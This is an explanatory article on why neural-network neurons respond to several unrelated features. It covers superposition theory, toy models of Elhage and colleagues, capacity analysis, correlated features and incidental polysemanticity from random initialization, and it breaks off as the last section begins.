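# Why neurons respond to several unrelated features: saving space or accident of training

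## Neurons, features and the ways a neuron can mix them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number, called its activation. It multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common such function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the loss, which measures the network's error on its task. Engineers don't choose what each neuron detects, so researchers have to find out afterwards, mostly by looking for inputs that activate it strongly.

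Many neurons are easy to describe. InceptionV1, an image classifier that some papers call GoogLeNet, has neurons for curves of a particular orientation and neurons for dog heads. But neuron 55 in its layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that these do not share some subtle visual property. They used feature visualization, a technique that gradually alters an image to raise a neuron's activation. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing monosemantic.

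Olah and colleagues hoped to read a network roughly as one reads a program, by naming what each neuron detects and then treating the weights between named neurons as rules. This works in places. For example, InceptionV1 has a car neuron whose incoming weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Neurons with several unrelated meanings make this approach harder. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and its value does not show which of them the network uses.

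Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows one in GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) cites a rough indication of how few neurons in such models are simple. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. The rest may not all be polysemantic, since some may follow no recognizable pattern.

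### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog". Which properties should count is not fully settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the standard reference on the subject. Counting any function of the input is too loose, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". A definition limited to properties humans understand would exclude too much, since a protein-folding model may detect a chemical structure that nobody has described yet. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The definition is a bigger problem for explaining why neurons are polysemantic, because it assumes that each feature gets its own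 neuron when there is enough room, which is close to the point in dispute.

The activations of a layer form a vector. With two neurons, this vector is a point in a plane, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis. An input that produces activations of 3 and 0.5 is at (3, 0.5). With m neurons, the vector is a point in an m-dimensional activation space, and each neuron is one axis of that space.

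Most work in this area assumes that a feature moves the point in a fixed direction. If the dog feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), then a dog at strength 2 adds (1.2, 1.6) to the activation vector, whatever else the picture contains. For n features with strengths x₁ to xₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the activation vector is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ.

We read a feature back by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction, which here gives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, its original strength. When two directions are not perpendicular, reading one feature also picks up some of the other. This error is called interference. Superposition means storing features along overlapping directions from which they can still be read back, typically because n is larger than m.

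The best-known example of feature directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". But the assumption that each feature corresponds to a single direction is an approximation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list many representations that no single direction describes in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

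Features are also sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If dogs and cars each appear independently in one photograph out of 100, both appear in only one out of 10,000, so interference between the two seldom does harm.

Features have some incentive to align with neurons when a layer's axes affect what the network computes. Nobody expects this alignment in a word embedding, because one can multiply all the embedding vectors by an invertible matrix, build the inverse into the next layer's weights, and get a network that behaves identically although every coordinate has changed. A ReLU makes the axes matter. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer like this has a privileged basis, and they use the word "neuron" only for its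 axes. The hidden layers of image networks and the transformer sublayers called MLPs have a privileged basis. The residual stream, the running sum that transformer layers read from and add to, does not. Even in a layer with a privileged basis, features don't always align with neurons, as neuron 55 shows.

### How the observation became a theory

Since the 1960s, neuroscientists have discussed cells with several meanings, a phenomenon they call mixed selectivity. In modern image networks, the observation grew out of a milder one, that a neuron can respond to different forms of a single concept. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) described a neuron that also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion, though the nine images that activated it most strongly were all human faces.

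In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) looked for the different forms a neuron's feature can take, which they called facets. They sorted the images that strongly activated a neuron into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and started feature visualization from each average. For the network's output neurons, the facets made sense. The "grocery store" neuron, for example, yielded rows of produce, a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot. Neurons in the hidden layers were harder to interpret. One produced something like a scuba diver crossed with a turtle. Its top 15 images included whales and sharks, which suggested a neuron for "something underwater", but the top 1,000 also contained bells, human faces and trucks, and the synthetic images kept showing a round pattern like a pair of goggles. Nguyen and colleagues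 could not decide whether the neuron truly mixed different features, detected some abstract concept, or was one part of a code spread across many neurons. Because "unrelated" is a human judgement, a neuron that looks polysemantic may track a property that nobody thought to check.

The cat-and-car neuron first appeared a year later, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues. They generated several images at once for unit 55, rewarding the set for being diverse, and got cats, foxes and cars. They concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. Random directions in activation space also often looked meaningful, but less often than the neuron axes did, so neurons were not arbitrary units either. Black and colleagues credit this article and the supplement to the 2016 paper as perhaps the first to explicitly identify neurons that respond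 to unrelated features.

The clean car neuron described above sits in layer mixed4c. In the next layer, the car feature has no neuron of its own and is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues named this superposition and proposed that it saves neurons for more important tasks, with little harm as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. The argument has some force, because the network had separated cars from dogs one layer earlier and so was evidently able to keep them apart. But they observed only the spreading and inferred the saving. The circuit does not show that the later layer was short of neurons or that a separate car neuron would have raised the loss.

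In 2020, "superposition" meant spreading a feature over many neurons. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues used it to mean representing more features than there are dimensions, which is a much stronger condition. This change in meaning probably caused some of the later confusion between polysemanticity and superposition.

### Ways to give one neuron two meanings

Two neurons and two or three features are enough to show the different ways a neuron can come to respond to a second feature. If we ignore the nonlinearity for now, then when a feature is present alone at strength 1, neuron 1's activation equals the first coordinate of the feature's direction and neuron 2's equals the second.

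| Arrangement | Feature directions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dot products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | dog (1, 0); car (0, 1) | dog 1, car 0 | dog 0, car 1 | 0 |
| Rotated | dog (1, 1)/√2; car (1, −1)/√2 | dog 0.71, car 0.71 | dog 0.71, car −0.71 | 0 |
| Packed | dog (1/2, √3/2); car (1/2, −√3/2); tree (−1, 0) | dog 0.5, car 0.5, tree −1 | dog 0.87, car −0.87, tree 0 | −0.5 for each pair |
| One axis, same sign | dog (1, 0); car (1, 0) | dog 1, car 1 | dog 0, car 0 | 1 |
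| One axis, opposite signs | dog (1, 0); car (−1, 0) | dog 1, car −1 | dog 0, car 0 | −1 |

In the rotated arrangement, both neurons respond to both features, but the layer loses no information. A dog at strength 2 and a car at strength 1 give h = (3, 1)/√2, or about (2.12, 0.71). The dot product of h with the dog direction is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and with the car direction it is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which are the original strengths. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, but a rotation leaves the overlaps between feature directions unchanged.

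With a ReLU on each neuron, the rotation can lose information. A dog at strength 1 with a car at strength 2 gives (3, −1)/√2, which the ReLU cuts to (2.12, 0), and a car alone at strength 3 ends up at the same point. If features only raise activations from zero, their directions have no negative coordinates. Every term in the dot product of two such directions is then zero or positive, so the directions are perpendicular only if they share no neurons. Pure rotation can therefore explain a polysemantic neuron only where some coordinates are negative: before the nonlinearity, behind a nonlinearity that lets negative values through, or where one feature lowers an activation that something else has raised. This restricts the explanation considerably for ReLU layers, but it still allows directions that are merely oblique, such as (1, 1)/√2 and (1, 0), which a suitable linear map can separate perfectly.

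A neuron may mix features because the mixture is useful for the computation. Chan gives the example of multiplying two independent numbers, x and y. Since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, a small ReLU network can approximate the product with neurons that respond to x + y and x − y, and Chan found that trained four-neuron networks do roughly this. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would call these neurons polysemantic. The network has more than enough neurons for two quantities, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the mixing. One could reply that x + y and x − y are the real features, so the neurons aren't polysemantic, and Chan has some sympathy for that reply.

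In the packed arrangement, no rotation can give each of the three features its own axis, because a plane has only two. A dog alone at strength 1 produces a readout of 1 for dog and −1/2 for each of the other features. Applying a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which makes the readout exact. When a dog and a car appear together, h is (1, 0) and the readout for each is only 1/2. When all three features appear, their directions cancel and h is (0, 0), the same as for an empty picture, so no readout method can distinguish the two. The arrangement is useful to the extent that features rarely appear together.

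In the last two rows of the table, both features lie on neuron 1 and neuron 2 is unused. If the signs agree, the neuron carries only the sum of the features, so later layers cannot distinguish a dog from a car. If the signs differ, a positive value means a dog and a negative value means a car, and this reading fails only when both are present, which happens with probability p² if the features are independent and each has probability p. In both cases, moving the car feature to neuron 2 would have removed all the interference.

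### What follows from a polysemantic neuron

Chan wrote the 2024 post because researchers and grantmakers kept conflating polysemanticity, which is a property of neurons, with superposition, which is a property of directions. The rotated arrangement is polysemantic without superposition, so polysemanticity does not establish superposition. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large language models, where they consider superposition still a hypothesis.

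Inferring polysemanticity from superposition is safer than the reverse, but it needs conditions. If a layer holds more features than neurons, and every feature affects at least one neuron, then some neuron must respond to two or more features. That neuron is not polysemantic if the features are related, like two curves of nearly the same orientation. Word embeddings can also be in superposition without having any neurons in the strict sense.

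Showing that features overlap does not establish why they do. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition only if there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires the features' directions to overlap and the features to still be read successfully. If the dog and car features are sparse, putting them on one axis with opposite signs meets that definition, even when the neuron next to them is unused.

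Chan lists other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. One neuron may jointly represent features that tend to occur together, although this hardly explains neurons whose meanings are unrelated. A network may also represent something nonlinearly, so that no direction has a fixed meaning. When Black and colleagues scaled up one layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, without changing their direction, the network classified it as a cheetah. Training may also stop short of a clean solution. With sparse features, the loss penalizes mixing only on the rare inputs where both features are present, and regularization or gradient noise may outweigh this weak penalty. In informal checks, Chan trained one-layer networks on tasks that have a clean solution with zero loss, such as taking the absolute value of each entry in a sparse vector. The networks often got stuck at a low but nonzero loss.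 Much wider networks did reach zero loss, but their neurons still appeared polysemantic.

Chan nevertheless thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, and had no demonstration that the alternative occurs in them. Two years later, Shi and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

Two of these causes are the basis of rival theories. According to superposition theory, features share neurons because the network has more features to store than dimensions, and sharing lowers the loss. According to the theory of incidental polysemanticity, random initialization can place two features on the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap, even when there are spare neurons. If neuron 55's layer were much wider, cats and cars would eventually get their own neurons under the first theory,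 but could well end up sharing one again under the second.

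## How limited width makes shared dimensions pay

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so it is hard to say whether there are too many of them for a layer. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features in a toy model. Each input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is present with probability p, which is small for sparse features, and when present it has a random strength between 0 and 1.

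The network has to squeeze the n numbers through a layer with m dimensions and rebuild them on the other side:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ, so h is the same weighted sum of directions as before. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads back every feature at once, and the bias b adds a constant to each readout before the ReLU. Written out for feature i, this is

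x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features and is the interference. Training minimizes the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². The weight Iᵢ is the feature's importance, which stands in for how much a real task depends on it. A floppy-ear detector, for example, is worth a lot to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

The final ReLU matters a great deal. Without it, the loss behaves roughly like

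Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this linear case, storing more than m features never lowers the total loss, and the trained linear networks kept the m most important ones however sparse the features were. The ReLU removes negative interference on absent features, so some overlap adds no error, as in the packed arrangement of dog, car and tree. Errors then occur only when at least two features are present together, which becomes rare as p falls.

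### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, and we can work out its losses by hand. We assume that both features have importance 1 and are independent.

One option is to store the two features with opposite signs, W = (1, −1), with no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If at most one feature is present, both outputs are exact. Both features are present with probability p². Suppose feature 1 is the stronger in that case. The outputs are then x₁ − x₂ and 0, each too small by x₂, so the squared error is 2x₂², or twice the square of the weaker strength. The smaller of two independent uniform numbers has density 2(1 − t), so its mean square is ∫2(1 − t)t² dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Doubling this gives 1/3, so the average squared error from sharing is p²/3.

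The other option is to keep feature 1 and drop feature 2, with W = (1, 0). Feature 1 is then reconstructed exactly. Since h carries no information about feature 2, the best constant output for it is its mean, p/2, which the bias can supply. The mean square of feature 2 is p/3, so the remaining error is its variance, p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4. Dividing by p and collecting terms gives 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 from sharing and about 0.031 from dropping a feature. At p = 0.01, dropping a feature gives about 100 times the loss of sharing, because the loss from sharing shrinks with p² and the loss from dropping shrinks only with p.

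The exact threshold is not very meaningful because it depends on the setup. Letting training also change the length of the two weights slightly reduces the error from sharing and moves the threshold from 0.57 to about 0.58. A different distribution of strengths moves it further. Shi and colleagues analyze features that are either on or off. Two features that are on together then cancel completely, so sharing gives an error of 2p². Dropping one gives an error of p if the network always outputs zero for it, so the threshold is 1/2. If the network outputs the mean instead, the error is p(1 − p) and the threshold is 1/3. Shi and colleagues also show that no linear readout can explain more than half of either feature's variance here, however small p is, so the benefit depends on the ReLU.

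Unequal importance makes sharing less attractive. If feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I, sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, because each output has the same error when both features are present. Dropping feature 2 gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), and dropping feature 1 gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing has the lowest loss of the three when I is between 2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p). At p = 0.5, the second feature must be between 0.67 and 1.5 times as important as the first. At p = 0.1, the range is 0.06 to 17.5.

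Elhage and colleagues compared these three arrangements mathematically, then trained networks to see which ones emerged. They varied the second feature's importance, I, from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01, training ten networks at each point. The trained networks fell into the same three regions, where they dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features with opposite signs. Elhage and colleagues call the boundaries phase changes, by analogy with melting ice, because the best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross, even though each arrangement's loss changes smoothly with p and I.

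Three other groups replicated parts of the work, in comments published with the paper. Kshitij Sachan, then an intern at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found that some phase boundaries are gradual. McGrath also found an arrangement the original analysis had missed.

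In this "confused feature" regime, both weights are close to 1/√2 and have the same sign. Each output is then (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of the two features. One output is too high by half their difference and the other is too low by the same amount, so the total squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. Its mean is the variance of a single feature, p/3 − p²/4. Without biases, keeping one feature gives a mean squared error of p/3, so averaging is always better, and it is also better than opposite signs once p exceeds 4/7. At p = 0.8, the mean squared error is 0.11 for averaging, 0.21 for opposite signs, and 0.27 for keeping one feature.

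This complicates the simple explanation that networks share dimensions because features are sparse. Here the features are dense and independent, yet they still share one dimension. The network stores their average, which is the best it can do with one number and no bias, and nothing downstream can separate the two features. The shortage of width still causes the sharing, but through a different mechanism, and the two cases look the same if you check only which features the dimension responds to.

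### What larger networks learn

With more features, the same pattern appears in stages. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was present with probability 0.2, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposites and dropped only the least important. At probability 0.1, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions, and with 80 features in 20, behaved in much the same way. As features became rarer, the less important ones began sharing dimensions first and the most important ones last.

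If limited width causes features to share dimensions, sharing should disappear when there is room for every feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a 2026 replication, tested this with a layer of 20 dimensions, varying both the sparsity and the number of features. With 20 features, the networks with very sparse features still did not seem to give each one its own dimension after 1,500 training steps. The paper attributes this to incomplete training, because a rare feature appears in few batches and its weights receive few updates. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension at every level of sparsity, and the loss was close to zero. With more features than dimensions, sharing appeared, and it took less sparsity to produce it as the number of features per dimension rose.

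This supports the claim that limited width causes the sharing in this model. It also shows that a network that has not finished training can easily be mistaken for one that is short of space. The same mistake could happen with large networks, because many of the rarer features appear only a few times in their training data.

Theory now also covers some of the experiments. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss of similar networks whose activation function is a power function. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

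Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, asked when the decoder ReLU(WᵀWx + b) can identify exactly which features are present, assuming that each is either on or off. If the directions are spread out evenly enough, the decoder succeeds with high probability when the average number of features present is at most on the order of m/log n. To guarantee success for every combination of features, the number must stay around the order of √m, even with the best-spread directions. The proofs rely on a slightly negative bias, which trained toy networks also develop. This bias pushes small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it, but also shrinks the true signals a little. These results show that suitable directions exist, but not whether training finds them.

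### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues gave 400 features the same importance and sparsity and trained networks with 30 dimensions to see how features divide up the space when none is favoured. As p fell, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at 1 for a while, then settled at 1/2 over a wide range of p instead of declining smoothly. It settled there because nearly all the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

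They measured each feature's share of the space with a quantity that they call dimensionality and that later work calls capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

Here the sum includes feature i itself. If wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, only that term remains and Cᵢ = 1. Each overlap increases the denominator and reduces the capacity. For two opposite directions of length 1, the sum is 1 + 1, so each feature has half a dimension. For three directions of length 1 at 120° to each other, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/4, so each feature has 2/3 of a dimension. A dropped feature has capacity 0.

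The capacities of individual features clustered at a handful of such fractions, each belonging to a regular arrangement:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Pair of opposites | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes are known from the Thomson problem in physics, which concerns how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. They appear in both settings because, if the stored features all have directions of length 1 and there is no bias, only the interference part of the loss depends on the arrangement, and it acts as a repulsion between points on a sphere. A layer with many dimensions usually contains many small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes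 only with the few others in its own shape.

When features are no longer identical, the shapes distort and eventually change into different ones. Elhage and colleagues varied how often one feature appeared in a pentagon with p = 0.05. The other four directions moved away from that feature's direction as it became more frequent and toward it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution was to drop it and store the other four as two pairs.

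But training did not always find the best shape. Gradient descent had trouble moving between arrangements, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) helps explain this. In two dimensions, regular polygons with five to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. They remain critical points when there are extra features that the network drops. The loss has no downhill direction around these points, so a network that reaches one can stay there even if a different polygon would have a lower loss.

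In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. In nearly all of them, the features used almost all the available space, with capacities adding up to almost exactly the maximum, m. The paper also proves that full use of the space forces the features into separate groups in perpendicular subspaces, with the directions in each group spread evenly (a "tight frame"). All the shapes in the table are of this kind. The proof explains why the arrangements are orderly once the space is full, but not which of the many possible groupings a network will end up with. The networks matched the predicted grouping slightly less closely at high sparsity, where a few features were spread over several groups.

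The shapes probably transfer to real networks less well than the rest of the work. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly specific to the toy model, and they were more confident that superposition itself would carry over.

### Capacity as a budget

The comparisons so far treat each arrangement separately. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general way to see when sharing dimensions helps. It treats capacity as a limited total that training divides among the features. Each feature can receive between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m.

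If extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss, the best allocation uses the whole budget. Suppose two features each have part of a dimension. If a little more capacity would help the first more than the second, moving some from the second to the first lowers the loss. At the optimum, all features with fractional capacity must therefore have the same marginal return, meaning the same reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity. A feature whose return exceeds this level even with a full dimension keeps the full dimension, and one whose return is below it even at zero capacity gets none.

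Whether features share a dimension then depends on whether each additional part of it is worth less or more to a feature than the last. If returns diminish, the first half of a dimension is worth more than the second, so splitting it between two equally important features is better than giving it all to one. If returns increase, half a dimension is worth less than half as much as a whole one, so each feature gets a whole dimension or none.

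Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that computes something, in contrast to the earlier toy model, which only stores and rebuilds its input. The target is a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each of the m neurons squares its input, and the network adds up the results and a bias. Suppose that a neuron has weights a and c on two features. Then its output is

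(ax₁ + cx₂)² = a²x₁² + c²x₂² + 2acx₁x₂.

The first two terms are useful. The third is a product that does not occur in the target, and it is the price of sharing. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

Here k is the kurtosis of a feature, the average of its fourth power when its variance is 1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large has a high kurtosis. The factor k − 1 is the variance of xᵢ², so it measures how much of the target's variation comes from that feature, and therefore how much error the network adds by dropping it. The unwanted products have the same variance whatever the kurtosis. As features become sparser, dropping one adds more error, while a given overlap adds the same amount.

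To find the threshold, we choose the best length for wᵢ at a given capacity Cᵢ and differentiate the loss. The marginal return comes out as

2 [ (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2) ]².

If k is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so returns diminish and sharing can be optimal. If k is below 3, the denominator shrinks and returns increase, so the network should give each of the m most important features its own dimension and drop the rest. At k = 3, returns are constant and sharing makes no difference.

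The table illustrates the effect with six equally important features and three neurons. It compares the loss when each feature gets half a dimension with the loss when three features each get a whole one. The second column gives the probability p that a feature is present, for each kurtosis k. This assumes that a present feature is uniformly distributed over a range centered on zero, so k = 9/(5p).

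| Kurtosis | Probability of presence | Loss with six features sharing | Loss with three features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 0.16 | 10 | 30 |

Now suppose one of the six features has importance v relative to the others, and all six have kurtosis 11. If that feature has a whole dimension, the other five share the remaining two, with a capacity of 0.4 each. The bracket in the formula is then 10/(8 × 0.4 + 2) ≈ 1.92 for each of the five and 10v/10 = v for the feature with its own dimension. That feature should therefore get a whole dimension once it is about 1.92 times as important as the others. If the network drops it instead, the other five share all three dimensions, with a capacity of 0.6 each and a bracket of about 1.47. The dropped feature's bracket is 5v, so dropping it is right only when v is below about 0.29. Between these two values of v,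 all six features share the three dimensions.

In this example, a feature that is 2.5 times as important as the rest always gets its own dimension, however sparse the features are. But when Scherlis and colleagues trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with six features and three dimensions, a feature could keep sharing dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. Capacities also stayed close to 1/2 over a large region. In the quadratic model, all the sharing features form one large block in which each overlaps with many others, whereas the earlier model tends to form small separate groups. This difference matters for interpretability because a neuron that mixes two features is much easier to understand than one that mixes fifty.

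In both models, very important features get their own dimension, unimportant ones get nothing, and those in between share if they are sparse enough. The kurtosis threshold should not be applied to other networks. As Shi and colleagues point out, it assumes a quadratic loss and independent features with mean zero, and it describes the best possible allocation, which training may not reach. Capacity is a purely geometric measure, so we cannot infer from it how accurately a later layer can read a feature or whether any later layer uses it.

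### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same photograph, and so do windows and doors. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of this using groups of features that were always present or absent together. When the network had enough dimensions, it gave the features in a group perpendicular directions, even if they overlapped with features from other groups. With fewer dimensions, it placed the features in a group side by side. If those features were also active often, it merged them into a single direction, their average. It put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, where they could not interfere.

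This lets superposition theory explain why a polysemantic neuron's meanings are so often unrelated. Sharing causes the least interference between features that seldom appear together, and unrelated features seldom do. Neuron 55, which responds to cats and cars, fits this explanation well, although pairing features at random would usually produce unrelated meanings too.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested how far correlations between features determine which ones share dimensions, by training ten networks from different random starting points and checking whether the same pairs of features overlapped in each. With 30 features in 10 dimensions, the agreement between networks, measured as a correlation, was only 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated. It rose to 0.26 when features were correlated in pairs and to 0.88 when correlations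 ran through the whole set. So even where features share dimensions because space is short, which ones share is largely a matter of chance unless the data have strong structure.

Interference between correlated features can be useful, whereas the standard account treats it as noise that the ReLU has to remove. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) replaced the synthetic features with the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of text, and the network had to rebuild the list through a narrow layer. The network gave "December" and "Christmas", which often appear together, overlapping directions. As a result, "December" raised the readout for "Christmas", which makes the readout more accurate when both words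 are present. If all twelve months appear, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel.

The network's reconstruction of the word "Beatles" shows how much a feature can rely on others. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. It did much better on real text, where the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias mostly kept the network from wrongly outputting "Beatles" when similar words appeared without it.

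Limited width still drives this kind of sharing. Words formed clusters by meaning with 200 dimensions, and the clusters were weaker with 800. But they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Storing n features separately and filtering out the interference takes directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about n. If the data vary mainly along m combinations of features, the network can store those combinations with a total of only m. So penalizing large weights can produce overlap, just as a lack of space can. Language models are usually trained with weight decay.

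Some overlap between features reflects real relationships in the data, which complicates the picture of superposition as a way to pack unrelated features. Most people would not call a neuron polysemantic for responding to both "December" and "Christmas". Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In a network that represented bags of words in 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear readout. A bag of words is much simpler than what a language model represents, and nobody has yet worked out in general when one mechanism takes over from the other.

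### From shared dimensions to polysemantic neurons

Most of these results are about dimensions rather than neurons. The narrow layer in the basic toy model has no nonlinearity and therefore no privileged basis. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, making it h = ReLU(Wx), and trained networks with ten features and five neurons.

When p was at least 0.5, each neuron responded to one feature, and the network dropped the other five features. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. At around p = 0.05 to 0.08, all five neurons were polysemantic and together stored eight features. Below that, each feature activated two neurons, and because five neurons form ten pairs, each of the ten features could have its own pair. The same network could thus contain both single-feature and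 polysemantic neurons, as real networks do, with the single-feature neurons representing the important features.

These are the best results of 1,000 training runs at each setting, chosen because small networks of this kind are hard to train. They are better evidence of which arrangement has the lowest loss than of what a single run will produce. The hidden ReLU is also somewhat artificial here, since copying an input doesn't require one. When the hidden layer had a bias, training moved the neurons into the range where the ReLU has no effect. Networks trained to compute absolute values, which does require a nonlinearity, showed a similar shift from clean to polysemantic neurons.

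Sharing almost certainly lowers the loss in these models. We can calculate the loss with and without it, and training usually moves towards whichever arrangement has the lower loss. When Elhage and colleagues removed the sharing by penalizing the hidden layer's activations, the loss went up.

The evidence that this holds in real networks is much weaker. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, as the theory predicts if high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges. But later layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways. Applying any of the thresholds above to the layer that contains neuron 55 would require knowing how many features the layer represents, how often each feature occurs, and how much the loss would rise without it. Elhage and colleagues listed estimating such quantities as an open problem.

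Even with those numbers, the calculation would only compare finished arrangements. It could show that putting cats and cars on one neuron gives a lower loss than dropping one of them, but a network that started training with both features on that neuron might have kept them there even if it had room to separate them.

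## How random initialization can put two features on one neuron

A network starts training with random weights, so every neuron responds weakly to many features at first. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) argued in *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report posted on an online forum, that these chance responses can determine which features end up sharing a neuron. Training strengthens the weak responses that happen to be useful. If something also favours sparse activations, the neuron that starts with the strongest response to a feature tends to become the only one representing it. If the same neuron starts with the strongest response to both dogs and airplanes, it may end up representing both, even if hundreds of other neurons stay unused. Lecomte and colleagues call the result incidental polysemanticity because the network could have reached an equally low loss without it.

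### A network with neurons to spare

They demonstrated this in a variant of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The layer has at least as many neurons as there are features, so m ≥ n. Each input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The loss includes a penalty on the hidden activations. There are no biases, so the output is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx).

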